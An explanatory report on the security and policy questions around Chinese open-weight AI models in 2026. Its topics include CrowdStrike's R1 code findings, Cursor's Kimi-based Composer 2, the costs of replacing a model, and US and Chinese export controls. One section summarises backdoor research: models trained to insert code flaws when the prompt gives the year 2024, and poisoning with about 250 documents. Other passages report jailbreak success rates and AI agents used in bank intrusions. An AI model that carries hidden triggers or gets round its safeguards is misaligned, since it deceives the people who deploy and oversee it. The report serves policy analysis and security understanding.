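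CrowdStrike ran the weights on its own machines, so the effect does not come from DeepSeek's servers. The company thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write bad code for people the Chinese government dislikes. It suggested that training the model to give officially acceptable answers had made it associate certain names with something bad, and that this had affected unrelated work. The study covers one developer's model from January 2025 and provides little evidence about Qwen or Kimi. The 19% figure matters more to most companies because it applies to ordinary prompts, which means someone has to review the code whether or not the prompt mentions Tibet.

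### Hidden behaviour planted in training

As of November 2026, CAISI, the British and Japanese institutes and CrowdStrike had not reported finding a planted behaviour in any released Chinese model. None of the tests described above was designed to find one. CAISI's benchmarks for GLM-5.2 measure what the model can do, whether attackers can hijack it and which requests it refuses. These benchmarks would miss a planted behaviour unless a test question happened to contain the trigger.

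Researchers have deliberately planted such behaviour in models, showing that it is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make models of several sizes produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase. Since developers everywhere train on text from the open web, an outsider could try this against an American model too.

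The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned in their November 2026 report that Chinese models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is correct, but ordinary evaluations may also miss such differences in American open-weight models. The argument for treating Chinese models differently rests on motive and law, since Beijing has reasons to want access to American software and Chinese companies would find it hard to refuse an order from the state. Whether that justifies a restriction without any known case is a political judgment that tests cannot settle.

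CrowdStrike's result shows that a word in the prompt changes what R1 does, but not that anyone intended the change, though it is sometimes mistaken for such a case. A rise from 19% to 27.2% would also be of little use to an attacker.

If a company hosts a model locally on a machine with no internet connection, a hidden behaviour cannot send data out, but it could still put flaws into code that the company later installs elsewhere.

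### Misuse of models that anyone can download

Misuse, in which the person running a model harms others with it, is the risk that depends most on openness, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw weights it has published. CAISI (2026) notes that people who host a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however strong they are. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Safeguards can be bypassed on open weights from any country, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Spark Open.

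Zhipu took more precautions than is usual. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Baptista and Chen describe those controls as systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to refuse malicious tasks. The training is built into the weights, but the screening and monitoring run on Zhipu's own service, so someone who downloads the model can run it without them.

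Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never got past those of the Claude models they tried. Anthropic sells Claude and competes with Zhipu, so it had an interest in the result. However, Irregular's findings are consistent with it. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

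Zhipu defends the release by arguing that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software also need strong tools, and should not depend on a few closed-model companies to choose who gets them. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders, but disagree with Zhipu about timing. One attacker is enough to exploit a flaw, but every user has to install the fix, so defenders benefit most when they have the tool first. Releasing it to everyone at once gives up that advantage.

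UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' list prices. Even a weaker model may be useful to an attacker, who could run V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The House committees called a series of attacks on South Korean banks an early warning. The attacks came to light on September 30, 2026. By mid-October the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Shinhan Bank, the worst hit of the large banks, said the attackers had exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers.

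Officials suspected early on that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese program that searches for ways into computer systems with little human help. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, quotes President Lee Jae Myung as saying only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) provides firmer evidence. It was published on October 7, after CrowdStrike's researchers identified servers the attacker had used. ARTEX has no model of its own and relies on one the user chooses. The attacker's copy mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

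The reported link to DeepSeek is well supported, though it rests largely on one company's reading of the attacker's files. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and with Grok 4.6, an American model. The attacker's identity is much less certain. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that CrowdStrike inferred from the tool and the prompts that the attacker spoke Chinese. One session contained personal details that pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but the same person had first entered a birth date that would make them 19, and nobody had verified either. Police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group.

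The case is weaker evidence about open weights than it first appears, because CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells API access (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks*, 2026). If so, the attacker used a hosted service, whose operator could in principle have noticed the attacks and cut them off. Publishing the weights may have helped by letting resellers offer the model cheaply, but the attacker did not need a private copy. Poor security was also a problem. The regulator found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed by October 8, and its chairman admitted that the response to AI-assisted attacks had been inadequate in some very basic areas.

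A second case followed within weeks. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying campaign against several high-value targets that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike gives the name "Panda" to groups it links to China. In both cases the attacker used models from different suppliers, so if one had been withdrawn, the attacker would probably have switched suppliers rather than ended the campaign.

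### How far to trust the tests

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules against Chinese AI companies and promotes American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's tests covered only one Chinese company, so they could not support such a broad conclusion. Eric Hartford, a developer of modified open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that NIST had offered no evidence of backdoors or of data leaving users' machines and had presented a political attack as science. He was right that the evaluation reported no backdoor, but its hijacking and jailbreaking results don't depend on one.

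Some of CAISI's measurements leave more room for bias than others. An exploit either runs or fails, and testers in three countries got similar scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. But someone has to decide which statements count as misleading party narratives, and that test measures agreement with only one government. Pan and Xu's study is valuable partly because it reached a similar conclusion without official involvement.

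CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 addresses some of the criticism. It describes the methods at length and reports the model's good results on hijacking. CAISI also repeated two of Zhipu's benchmark tests to check it had set the model up correctly.

The comparisons still favour closed models in one respect. In the tests of hijacking and refusals, CAISI compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, with the companies' filters left on, with GLM-5.2's bare weights. This fairly describes what a customer gets from each supplier, but it does not show that the American models themselves are safer, because a company hosting GLM-5.2 could add its own filters. To separate the effect of a model's nationality from the effect of its openness, a tester would have to compare Chinese and American open-weight models under the same conditions. Until Meta's return in the autumn of 2026, there were few strong American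 open-weight models for such a test.

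## Spring 2026: Chinese base models are found inside American products

A company can act on test results for Chinese models only if it knows it is using one. In March 2026, customers of the American coding tool Cursor learned that its new model, Composer 2, was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Two House committees then asked Airbnb and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, about their use of Chinese models, and later asked DoorDash similar questions. The companies' answers are some of the best public evidence of how much American products rely on Chinese models and how hard those models would be to replace.

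### How a developer identified Composer 2's base

Anysphere launched Composer 2 on March 19, advertising "frontier-level coding intelligence" at roughly a tenth of the running cost of leading American models. The company said it had further trained a base model but did not say which one, as the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) pointed out in a letter to Anysphere.

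A developer who posts as Fynn identified the base model within hours by intercepting and recording the requests Cursor sent to its server. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl", short for Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Anysphere had blocked this kind of interception in its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it again. The Decoder credited Moonshot employees with the discovery, but VentureBeat and the committees both trace it to an independent developer.

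Anysphere confirmed the connection the same day. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". VentureBeat suggested two motives, neither proven, for leaving it out. Investors valued Anysphere at $29.3 billion partly because they saw it as an AI research company, and a Chinese base could worry government and corporate customers.

### What the licence required

Moonshot publishes its K2 models under the MIT licence with an added condition, which it first used in July 2025. A company must "prominently display" the Kimi name in its product's interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month (quoted in Willison, 2026). The condition also covers derivatives, so it still applies if a company trains the model further.

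Anysphere probably exceeded the revenue limit. It had more than 50,000 business customers, and an average of just $400 a month from each would bring in more than $20 million a month. VentureBeat concluded that the company may not have met the licence's terms at launch.

But Anysphere used the model through Fireworks, under a partnership that Moonshot described as authorised. A private contract like this can replace the public terms. Moonshot also said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. Omitting Kimi's name therefore looks more like a failure to inform customers than a wrong against Moonshot.

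### What Anysphere added to Kimi

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the model's base. Anysphere tested three open models for this role, all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Kimi answered 83.2% of questions about programming libraries correctly, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, which measured how well a model tracked edits to a file and predicted Anysphere's private code. Anysphere picked Kimi because it was strong in general and ran efficiently on the company's systems.

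No American open model made the shortlist. VentureBeat attributes this to the limited choice that spring. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion, and developers thought it lost abilities when they retrained it heavily. Google's open Gemma 3 models had at most 27 billion weights, and Meta had never released the largest version of Llama 4. Nvidia published a stronger candidate, Nemotron 3 Super, only eight days before Composer 2 came out.

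Anysphere then trained Kimi in two stages. It first continued pretraining the model on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which the model attempted in copies of the Cursor environment with the same tools customers use. Lee Robinson, an Anysphere vice president, said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training.

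The added training made a large difference to the work Cursor does:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Anysphere's own engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (public) | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (public) | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

These scores come from Anysphere's own test software. Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi on the last test, and compared with that score there would be almost no gain. The improvement is greatest on Anysphere's own tasks, as expected for a model trained inside its product.

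Robinson's figure is evidence against the charge that Composer 2 was just Kimi under another name, but it does not show that Anysphere could easily do without Kimi, because the later training built on abilities the base already had. Composer 2.5, the next version, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### What Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress

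The committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb on April 29 and to DoorDash on July 31. They wanted to know where the models came from, how companies acquired them, and whether American open-weight models gave businesses a real alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees published their findings on November 20, calling the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

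Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, had called Qwen "fast and cheap". The House committees investigating Airbnb accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China.

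DoorDash uses a much wider range of Chinese models. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash defined this as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. At that minimum, all 25 families would cost only $125,000 in total, so the count may include many small projects.

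That would fit DoorDash's statement that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while the company could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

DoorDash had already disclosed one use of a Chinese model. On July 6, co-founder Andy Fang wrote that the company's automatic code reviewer sent simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. DoorDash said that in its own tests this pairing did better and cost less than the two Anthropic models it had been using (ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026)). The code reviewer is probably one of the easier uses to change, since DoorDash had a working version without Kimi not long before.

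### How a company replaces a model

The company first chooses a successor, which has to be good enough at the job, small enough to run on servers the company can afford, and released under a licence its lawyers accept. Public rankings can suggest candidates, but a company learns most by testing them on its own work, as Anysphere did.

Moving to a newer model from the same developer can still require legal work. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a stricter rule for companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. An inference provider that could host K2.5 freely may have to negotiate with Moonshot to host K3.

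The company then has to repeat its fine-tuning. Fine-tuning slightly changes many of a model's weights, and the changes work only in combination with the weights around them. Another model has different weights, often in a different arrangement, so the company can't copy the changes to it. Some companies keep their changes in a small separate file called an adapter, but an adapter also works only with its own base model.

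The company therefore trains the successor again on the same examples. This would be a very large job for Anysphere, because by Robinson's figure its own training took three times as much computing as the Kimi base, but it would not need a new method. Its researchers had also tried the first stage of training on a smaller Qwen model and found that the better the model learned to predict Anysphere's code, the better it did after reinforcement learning.

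If the old Chinese model wrote some of the training examples, a successor trained on them would learn partly from that model's answers, which is a form of distillation. A company that only needs to stop running a Chinese model could accept this, but one that has promised customers a product with no Chinese material would need new examples.

Engineers then rewrite the prompts, the standing instructions a product sends to the model with each request. They will have spent months adjusting the wording until the old model followed it reliably, and a new model may respond differently. They also have to adapt the tool connections. When a customer asks for a refund, the model writes a request to the refund system in a set format, and formats differ between models. The new model may also divide text into tokens differently, so a long document that fitted the old model's limit may exceed the new one's.

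Testing takes longer for products that affect customers directly. The company runs the successor on saved cases where it knows what a good answer looks like, and people review the answers that a program cannot check. It then usually gives the successor a small share of real requests before switching all users to it. A poor result may mean the engineers set the model up badly, as happened when Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3. Anysphere reduces that risk by testing each model inside a copy of its product.

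Finally, the company switches to the new model. If it rents the model from an inference provider, this may mean changing the model's name in its software. If it runs the model itself, the new one may need more memory or different chips, and the company will probably pay to run both for some weeks in case it has to switch back.

After the change, the company keeps most of what it has built, including its training examples, tests, customer records and the software around the model. It loses the tuned weights and much of the work that went into prompts. DoorDash's two estimates are so far apart because a model that summarises documents on request may have no tuned weights and one short prompt, while an embedded model can have many tuned weights and prompts.

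### A worked example of the cost

Suppose two companies each have to replace one embedded Chinese model. One is a large company with annual revenue of $10 billion, and the other is a start-up with $2 million. Both companies are hypothetical, and the figures below are assumptions.

An engineer costs $20,000 a month. The large company needs four engineers for six months, the longest time DoorDash gave, and the start-up needs two engineers for three months. The old model costs $3.50 per million output tokens, close to DeepSeek's price for V4-Pro, and the replacement costs twice as much. The large company generates five billion output tokens a month, about what Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries would use at 500 tokens each. The start-up generates two billion, because AI is its entire product.

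| | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | $480,000 | $120,000 |
| Computing for training, testing and running both models | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| One-off cost | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Extra running cost in the first year | $210,000 | $84,000 |
| Total in the first year | $810,000 | $234,000 |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.008% | 11.7% |

The large company pays about three and a half times as much as the start-up, but its revenue is 5,000 times as high. The table also leaves out the development time the start-up loses. If the start-up has six engineers, two of them spend three months rebuilding a product that customers already have, while competitors add features.

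The price of the replacement model matters even more than the cost of the engineering. If the start-up moved to a closed model at $25 per million output tokens, its running cost would rise by $516,000 a year, about a quarter of its revenue. Using a stronger model without fine-tuning might save some engineering, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. If gpt-oss-120b at $0.60 were good enough, the running cost would fall by almost $70,000 a year and the switch would pay for itself in a little over two years. A restriction on Chinese models is therefore expensive mainly for companies without an adequate American open model.

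Preparation lowers the one-off cost. If finding old training examples and writing tests would take 10 of the large company's 24 months of engineers' time, and two and a half of the start-up's six, then already having both ready would save the large company $200,000 and the start-up $50,000. The large company would finish in three and a half months instead of six, and the start-up in under two.

Keeping the material up to date also costs the large company $60,000 a year and the start-up $12,000, if it takes five days and one day of an engineer's time a month, respectively, and a month has 20 working days. The preparation pays for itself if the large company changes models once every three years or the start-up once every four. Many companies change more often than that without any pressure from Washington, as DoorDash did when it moved its code reviewer to Kimi and Fable, so part of the cost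 of a forced replacement is money the company would have spent later anyway.

### Effects on the software market

Fynn found Composer 2's base model because Anysphere had left its name in a request and had not blocked interception. Other companies can avoid both mistakes, so customers cannot assume that outsiders will discover a hidden base model. VentureBeat argued that companies currently have an incentive to hide a Chinese base model, because they get its quality and low price without the political questions.

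So far, investors do not appear to have punished Anysphere much. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August at an implied value of $60 billion, about twice the March valuation (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Anysphere nevertheless told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, though it had made no decision and gave no timetable. With SpaceX as its owner, Anysphere has access to far more computing power than most companies that build on Kimi, so it is better placed to train its own base model.

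ComplexDiscovery, which writes for legal and compliance staff, advises law departments to make every supplier of translation, transcription or document-review software identify its base models by name, version and developer. Customers can use the committees' letters as a template for their own questions. The committees asked companies for their security tests, or an explanation if they had done none, and their reasons for choosing each model. They also asked DoorDash for its plans to replace its model.

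The committees accuse Moonshot of distilling American models without permission, but they conceded to DoorDash that evidence of distillation does not by itself show that a model contains malicious code or another defect. Knowing who made a model helps a customer judge the risk of future legal trouble, but judging its security requires testing the model.

Insurers have reason to ask the same questions. A company is a worse risk for a policy that covers lost business or lawsuits if its product could become illegal to sell to some customers, or if it might need six months to replace a model. The prediction is that insurers will start asking, though no one has yet measured such a change. If they do, software companies will have to keep records of their models whether or not Congress requires it.

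Closed American vendors stand to gain when a company drops a Chinese model for which it has no open substitute. DoorDash's code reviewer, for example, ran entirely on Anthropic's models before the company added Kimi, and the simpler work might well return to them if DoorDash dropped Kimi. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have given Congress evidence of distillation by Chinese developers, therefore have a commercial interest in whether American companies drop Chinese models, as well as a grievance. American companies that publish weights, such as Meta and Nvidia, could also gain, but only if their models are good enough to retrain.

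Moving to a closed vendor brings a different risk, which is that the vendor may end access. On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed a cut-off date of November 12. This gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, given its experience with Elon Musk's other companies. Moonshot could not have cut off Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in the same way, so for Cursor the American supplier was less certain than the Chinese one that autumn.

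Small companies have the most to lose from a restriction, because they often need cheap models to keep their products affordable. According to a report posted on Slashdot, Flo Crivello, who runs the AI start-up Lindy, and Brian Armstrong of the much larger crypto company Coinbase have both publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs. The report also quotes a committee aide who was concerned that companies might have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

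### Who pays for restrictions, and who pays for delay

After the letter to DoorDash, Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry political and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a state newspaper, and China's developers benefit if Americans keep using their models. The cost argument is still sound, though incomplete, and the worked example suggests start-ups would bear the heaviest burden relative to their size.

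The committees acknowledge that companies have good reasons to choose Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), which quotes their letter to DoorDash, includes competitive abilities, lower costs and greater customisation among these reasons. But the committees argue that waiting would cost more, and warn against discovering in five years that much of the United States runs on Chinese AI and then having to pay for "another costly rip and replace effort".

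The phrase refers to Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that their products threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

Some of this applies well to AI models. Companies are again choosing a cheaper Chinese product that does the job, and small buyers are least able to refuse it. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, says that companies always neglect security when they can pay less up front. The committees also point out that models are harder to trace than radios.

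The comparison is weaker on cost. Replacing a radio means buying new hardware and sending a crew to every tower, while replacing a model mostly takes engineers' time, and the company can install the new one everywhere at once. At the $600,000 assumed for the large company, $5 billion would pay for about 8,300 replacements. Nobody knows whether American companies have more embedded Chinese models than that, but DoorDash's answer suggests that most uses would cost far less to replace.

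Models also go out of date much faster than telephone equipment. A carrier may keep a radio for ten years or more, and each purchase adds to the number that a later government would have to remove. A company that installs Kimi K2.5 today will probably want a better model within two or three years. If it chooses an American one then, it will have replaced the Chinese model without a special programme. Delay is a problem mainly if the replacement is also Chinese, or if nobody remembers which model the product uses.

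Waiting could also make replacement easier. When Anysphere chose Kimi in March 2026, a ban would have removed every open model on its shortlist. By October, Meta had released Muse Spark Open, which narrowed the gap considerably. A company that must replace a Chinese model in 2027 may have better American candidates than Anysphere had, if American developers keep publishing them. The committees accept part of this reasoning, since they want Washington to support American open-weight models as well as keep Chinese ones out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

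The case for acting early is strongest on record-keeping. A company can easily record which base model it used today, while the engineers who chose it still work there. In five years, after several rounds of fine-tuning and a few changes of supplier, reconstructing that information could take longer than replacing the model. The records would also make it cheaper to comply with a ban if Washington later imposed one, and keeping them would cost start-ups very little even if it never did.

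## June to October 2026: the United States and China start to control who gets their best models

A company that gives up a Chinese model often has to move to a closed American one, and in the summer of 2026 access to those became uncertain too. On June 12 the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two strongest models. In October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on the strongest Chinese models. The US restrictions limited who could use a model running on its owner's servers, while the Chinese proposal would leave that kind of use unrestricted and control the transfer of the model itself.

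### How American suppliers narrowed their customer lists

OpenAI's block of July 2024 depended on where a request came from, so a Chinese company with an office in Singapore could still be a customer. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route to its own models. It stopped serving any company, wherever it operated, that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic does not sell, such as China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve rival models through distillation.

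No government ordered this. Anthropic could enforce it fairly easily, because a company's owners are usually on record and seldom change. The Commerce Department's order nine months later depended on each user's nationality, which Anthropic had no quick way to check.

### The June order on Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without setting a general rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the licence requirement on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Press reports traced the order to an American company that had warned senior officials about a way round the models' safeguards. Researchers using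 it could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attack programs.

Anthropic responded by switching off both models worldwide, while its weaker models stayed available.

Commerce then relaxed the order. In a second letter on June 26, it allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the partners' foreign staff and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The control on Fable, the version for the general public, lasted 18 days, according to *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* by the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026). Reuters reported that officials lifted it after Anthropic added new safeguards. As of July 7, only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

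No general rule replaced the order. Wang Zhiyuan writes that Anthropic agreed to cooperate with government reviews of new models and to report security risks, and that Commerce kept the power to cut off access again. An executive order of June 2 had already created a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government before a release. On June 26 a second American developer launched its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. The developer called this a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process.

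Parts of the order's legal basis are weak. Commerce cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' hacking ability gave officials factual grounds for worrying about those services, but found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in every country. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS control remote access, which implies that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

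The practical argument for the order is that a hacker who can send requests to Mythos doesn't need its weights, so controlling only the weights would miss the danger that concerned officials. Security researchers who publicly opposed the order replied that it hurt defenders first. They were right about its original form, and the June 26 exemption addressed much of their objection by restoring access to Mythos for organisations that defend critical systems.

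Wang Zhiyuan argues that fear of losing access explains why several companies have built their own models on Chinese open weights. He names Cursor, the OpenAI-backed legal software company Harvey, and the information company Thomson Reuters. But Cursor made its choice three months before the June order. Wang's other explanation fits better, which is that a supplier can raise its prices, change its terms or start competing with its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving into law and programming. Thomson Reuters' head of technology compared using someone else's model to renting a house for years and owning nothing at the end.

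### The July talks in Beijing

Chinese officials were already discussing limits of their own when Commerce lifted the control on Fable. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026), a Reuters report of July 7, is based on three people familiar with meetings over the previous month. The commerce ministry led the talks, and officials from the state planning agency attended, as did Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

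The participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, closed and open, including some unreleased ones. Officials also talked about treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the scope was still under discussion and that any limits might apply only to future models. The ministries and companies did not comment. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

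In *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies saw the talks as mirroring the American order and described officials as caught between an open-source strategy that favours wide use and the danger of models that can hack. Two of Reuters' sources did say that Chinese authorities feared Washington would use Mythos against China, but some of Beijing's reasons dated from before June.

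The main case was Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in a Guangzhou news magazine, presents the case as a major reason for the new export controls. According to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, work on the controls began in the first half of 2026. The American order may have made that work more urgent, but it probably did not start it.

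In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed sorting open models into tiers, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic tools would only file a notice, those with more advanced technology would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay off public sites or inside China. The proposal would have gone further than anything Beijing has since published, but the experts had no power to make rules, and it isn't known how far officials considered it.

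### Chinese developers tighten their own terms

Chinese companies, meanwhile, were limiting what foreigners could do with their models, for commercial reasons. Moonshot's K2 licence of July 2025 only required large users to display the Kimi name, but its K3 licence of July 2026 requires large companies that sell access to models as a service to sign a separate agreement. The revenue at which these companies count as large also fell, from $20 million a month to $20 million a year.

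The new terms are aimed at businesses that earn money from free weights without having to pay the developer. Moonshot had already seen how much such businesses could earn. According to Wang Zhiyuan, Cursor's revenue was about $167 million a month when it launched Composer 2, more than eight times the limit in the K2.5 licence.

Some companies also keep their largest models closed. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion weights, is available only as a service. Alibaba kept its largest model of September 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed, but Rong lists an open version of Qwen3.8-Max a year later.

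Negotiated licences also make exports easier for the state to track. Anyone can use a model under the MIT licence without contacting its developer, so the developer never learns who the foreign users are. A negotiated licence specifies the foreign customer, the country and the price, and the Chinese government began asking for those details in October.

### What Announcement No. 48 would control

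On October 16 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries propose to prohibit 14 and restrict the other 26. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, while a restricted one can leave China only after a review governed by other Chinese laws.

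The table gives the main AI entries, drawn from the annex to the announcement as Token Runner and Rong report it.

| Technology | Proposed status | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited | The data used, whatever the model's size |
| Large models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service | Restricted | The data used, whatever the model's size |
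| Other large models | Restricted | Any one of: 10²⁶ training operations; 2 trillion weights; a place in the global top ten |
| Agents | Restricted | Various measures, such as planning at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once, or using at least 200 outside tools, each with minimum success rates |
| Agents of that standard built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited | Performance and purpose |
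| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | Purpose |
| AI that helps find software flaws | Restricted | Purpose |
| AI chip design | Restricted | 14 nanometres or finer, and advanced packaging |
| Technology for computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 AI chips |

Under China's data security law, "core data" bears directly on national security or the foundations of the economy, and "important data" is the next level down. These entries matter little to a developer that trains on ordinary web text. The draft's effect on open releases will depend on the three tests for other large models.

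The US AI Diffusion rule used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is far above what at least some leading open models have needed. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses on that token. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token, and Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirty-fifth of the threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and the training of the earlier model that K2.5 was built on, but several times as much computing would still be well below the threshold.

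The size test is easier to meet because these models have a very large number of weights but use only a few at a time, which makes them cheap to run. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, an Associated Press article, that Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion weights, though the draft names no models. A developer could stay under this limit by publishing a model slightly smaller than the best it could make.

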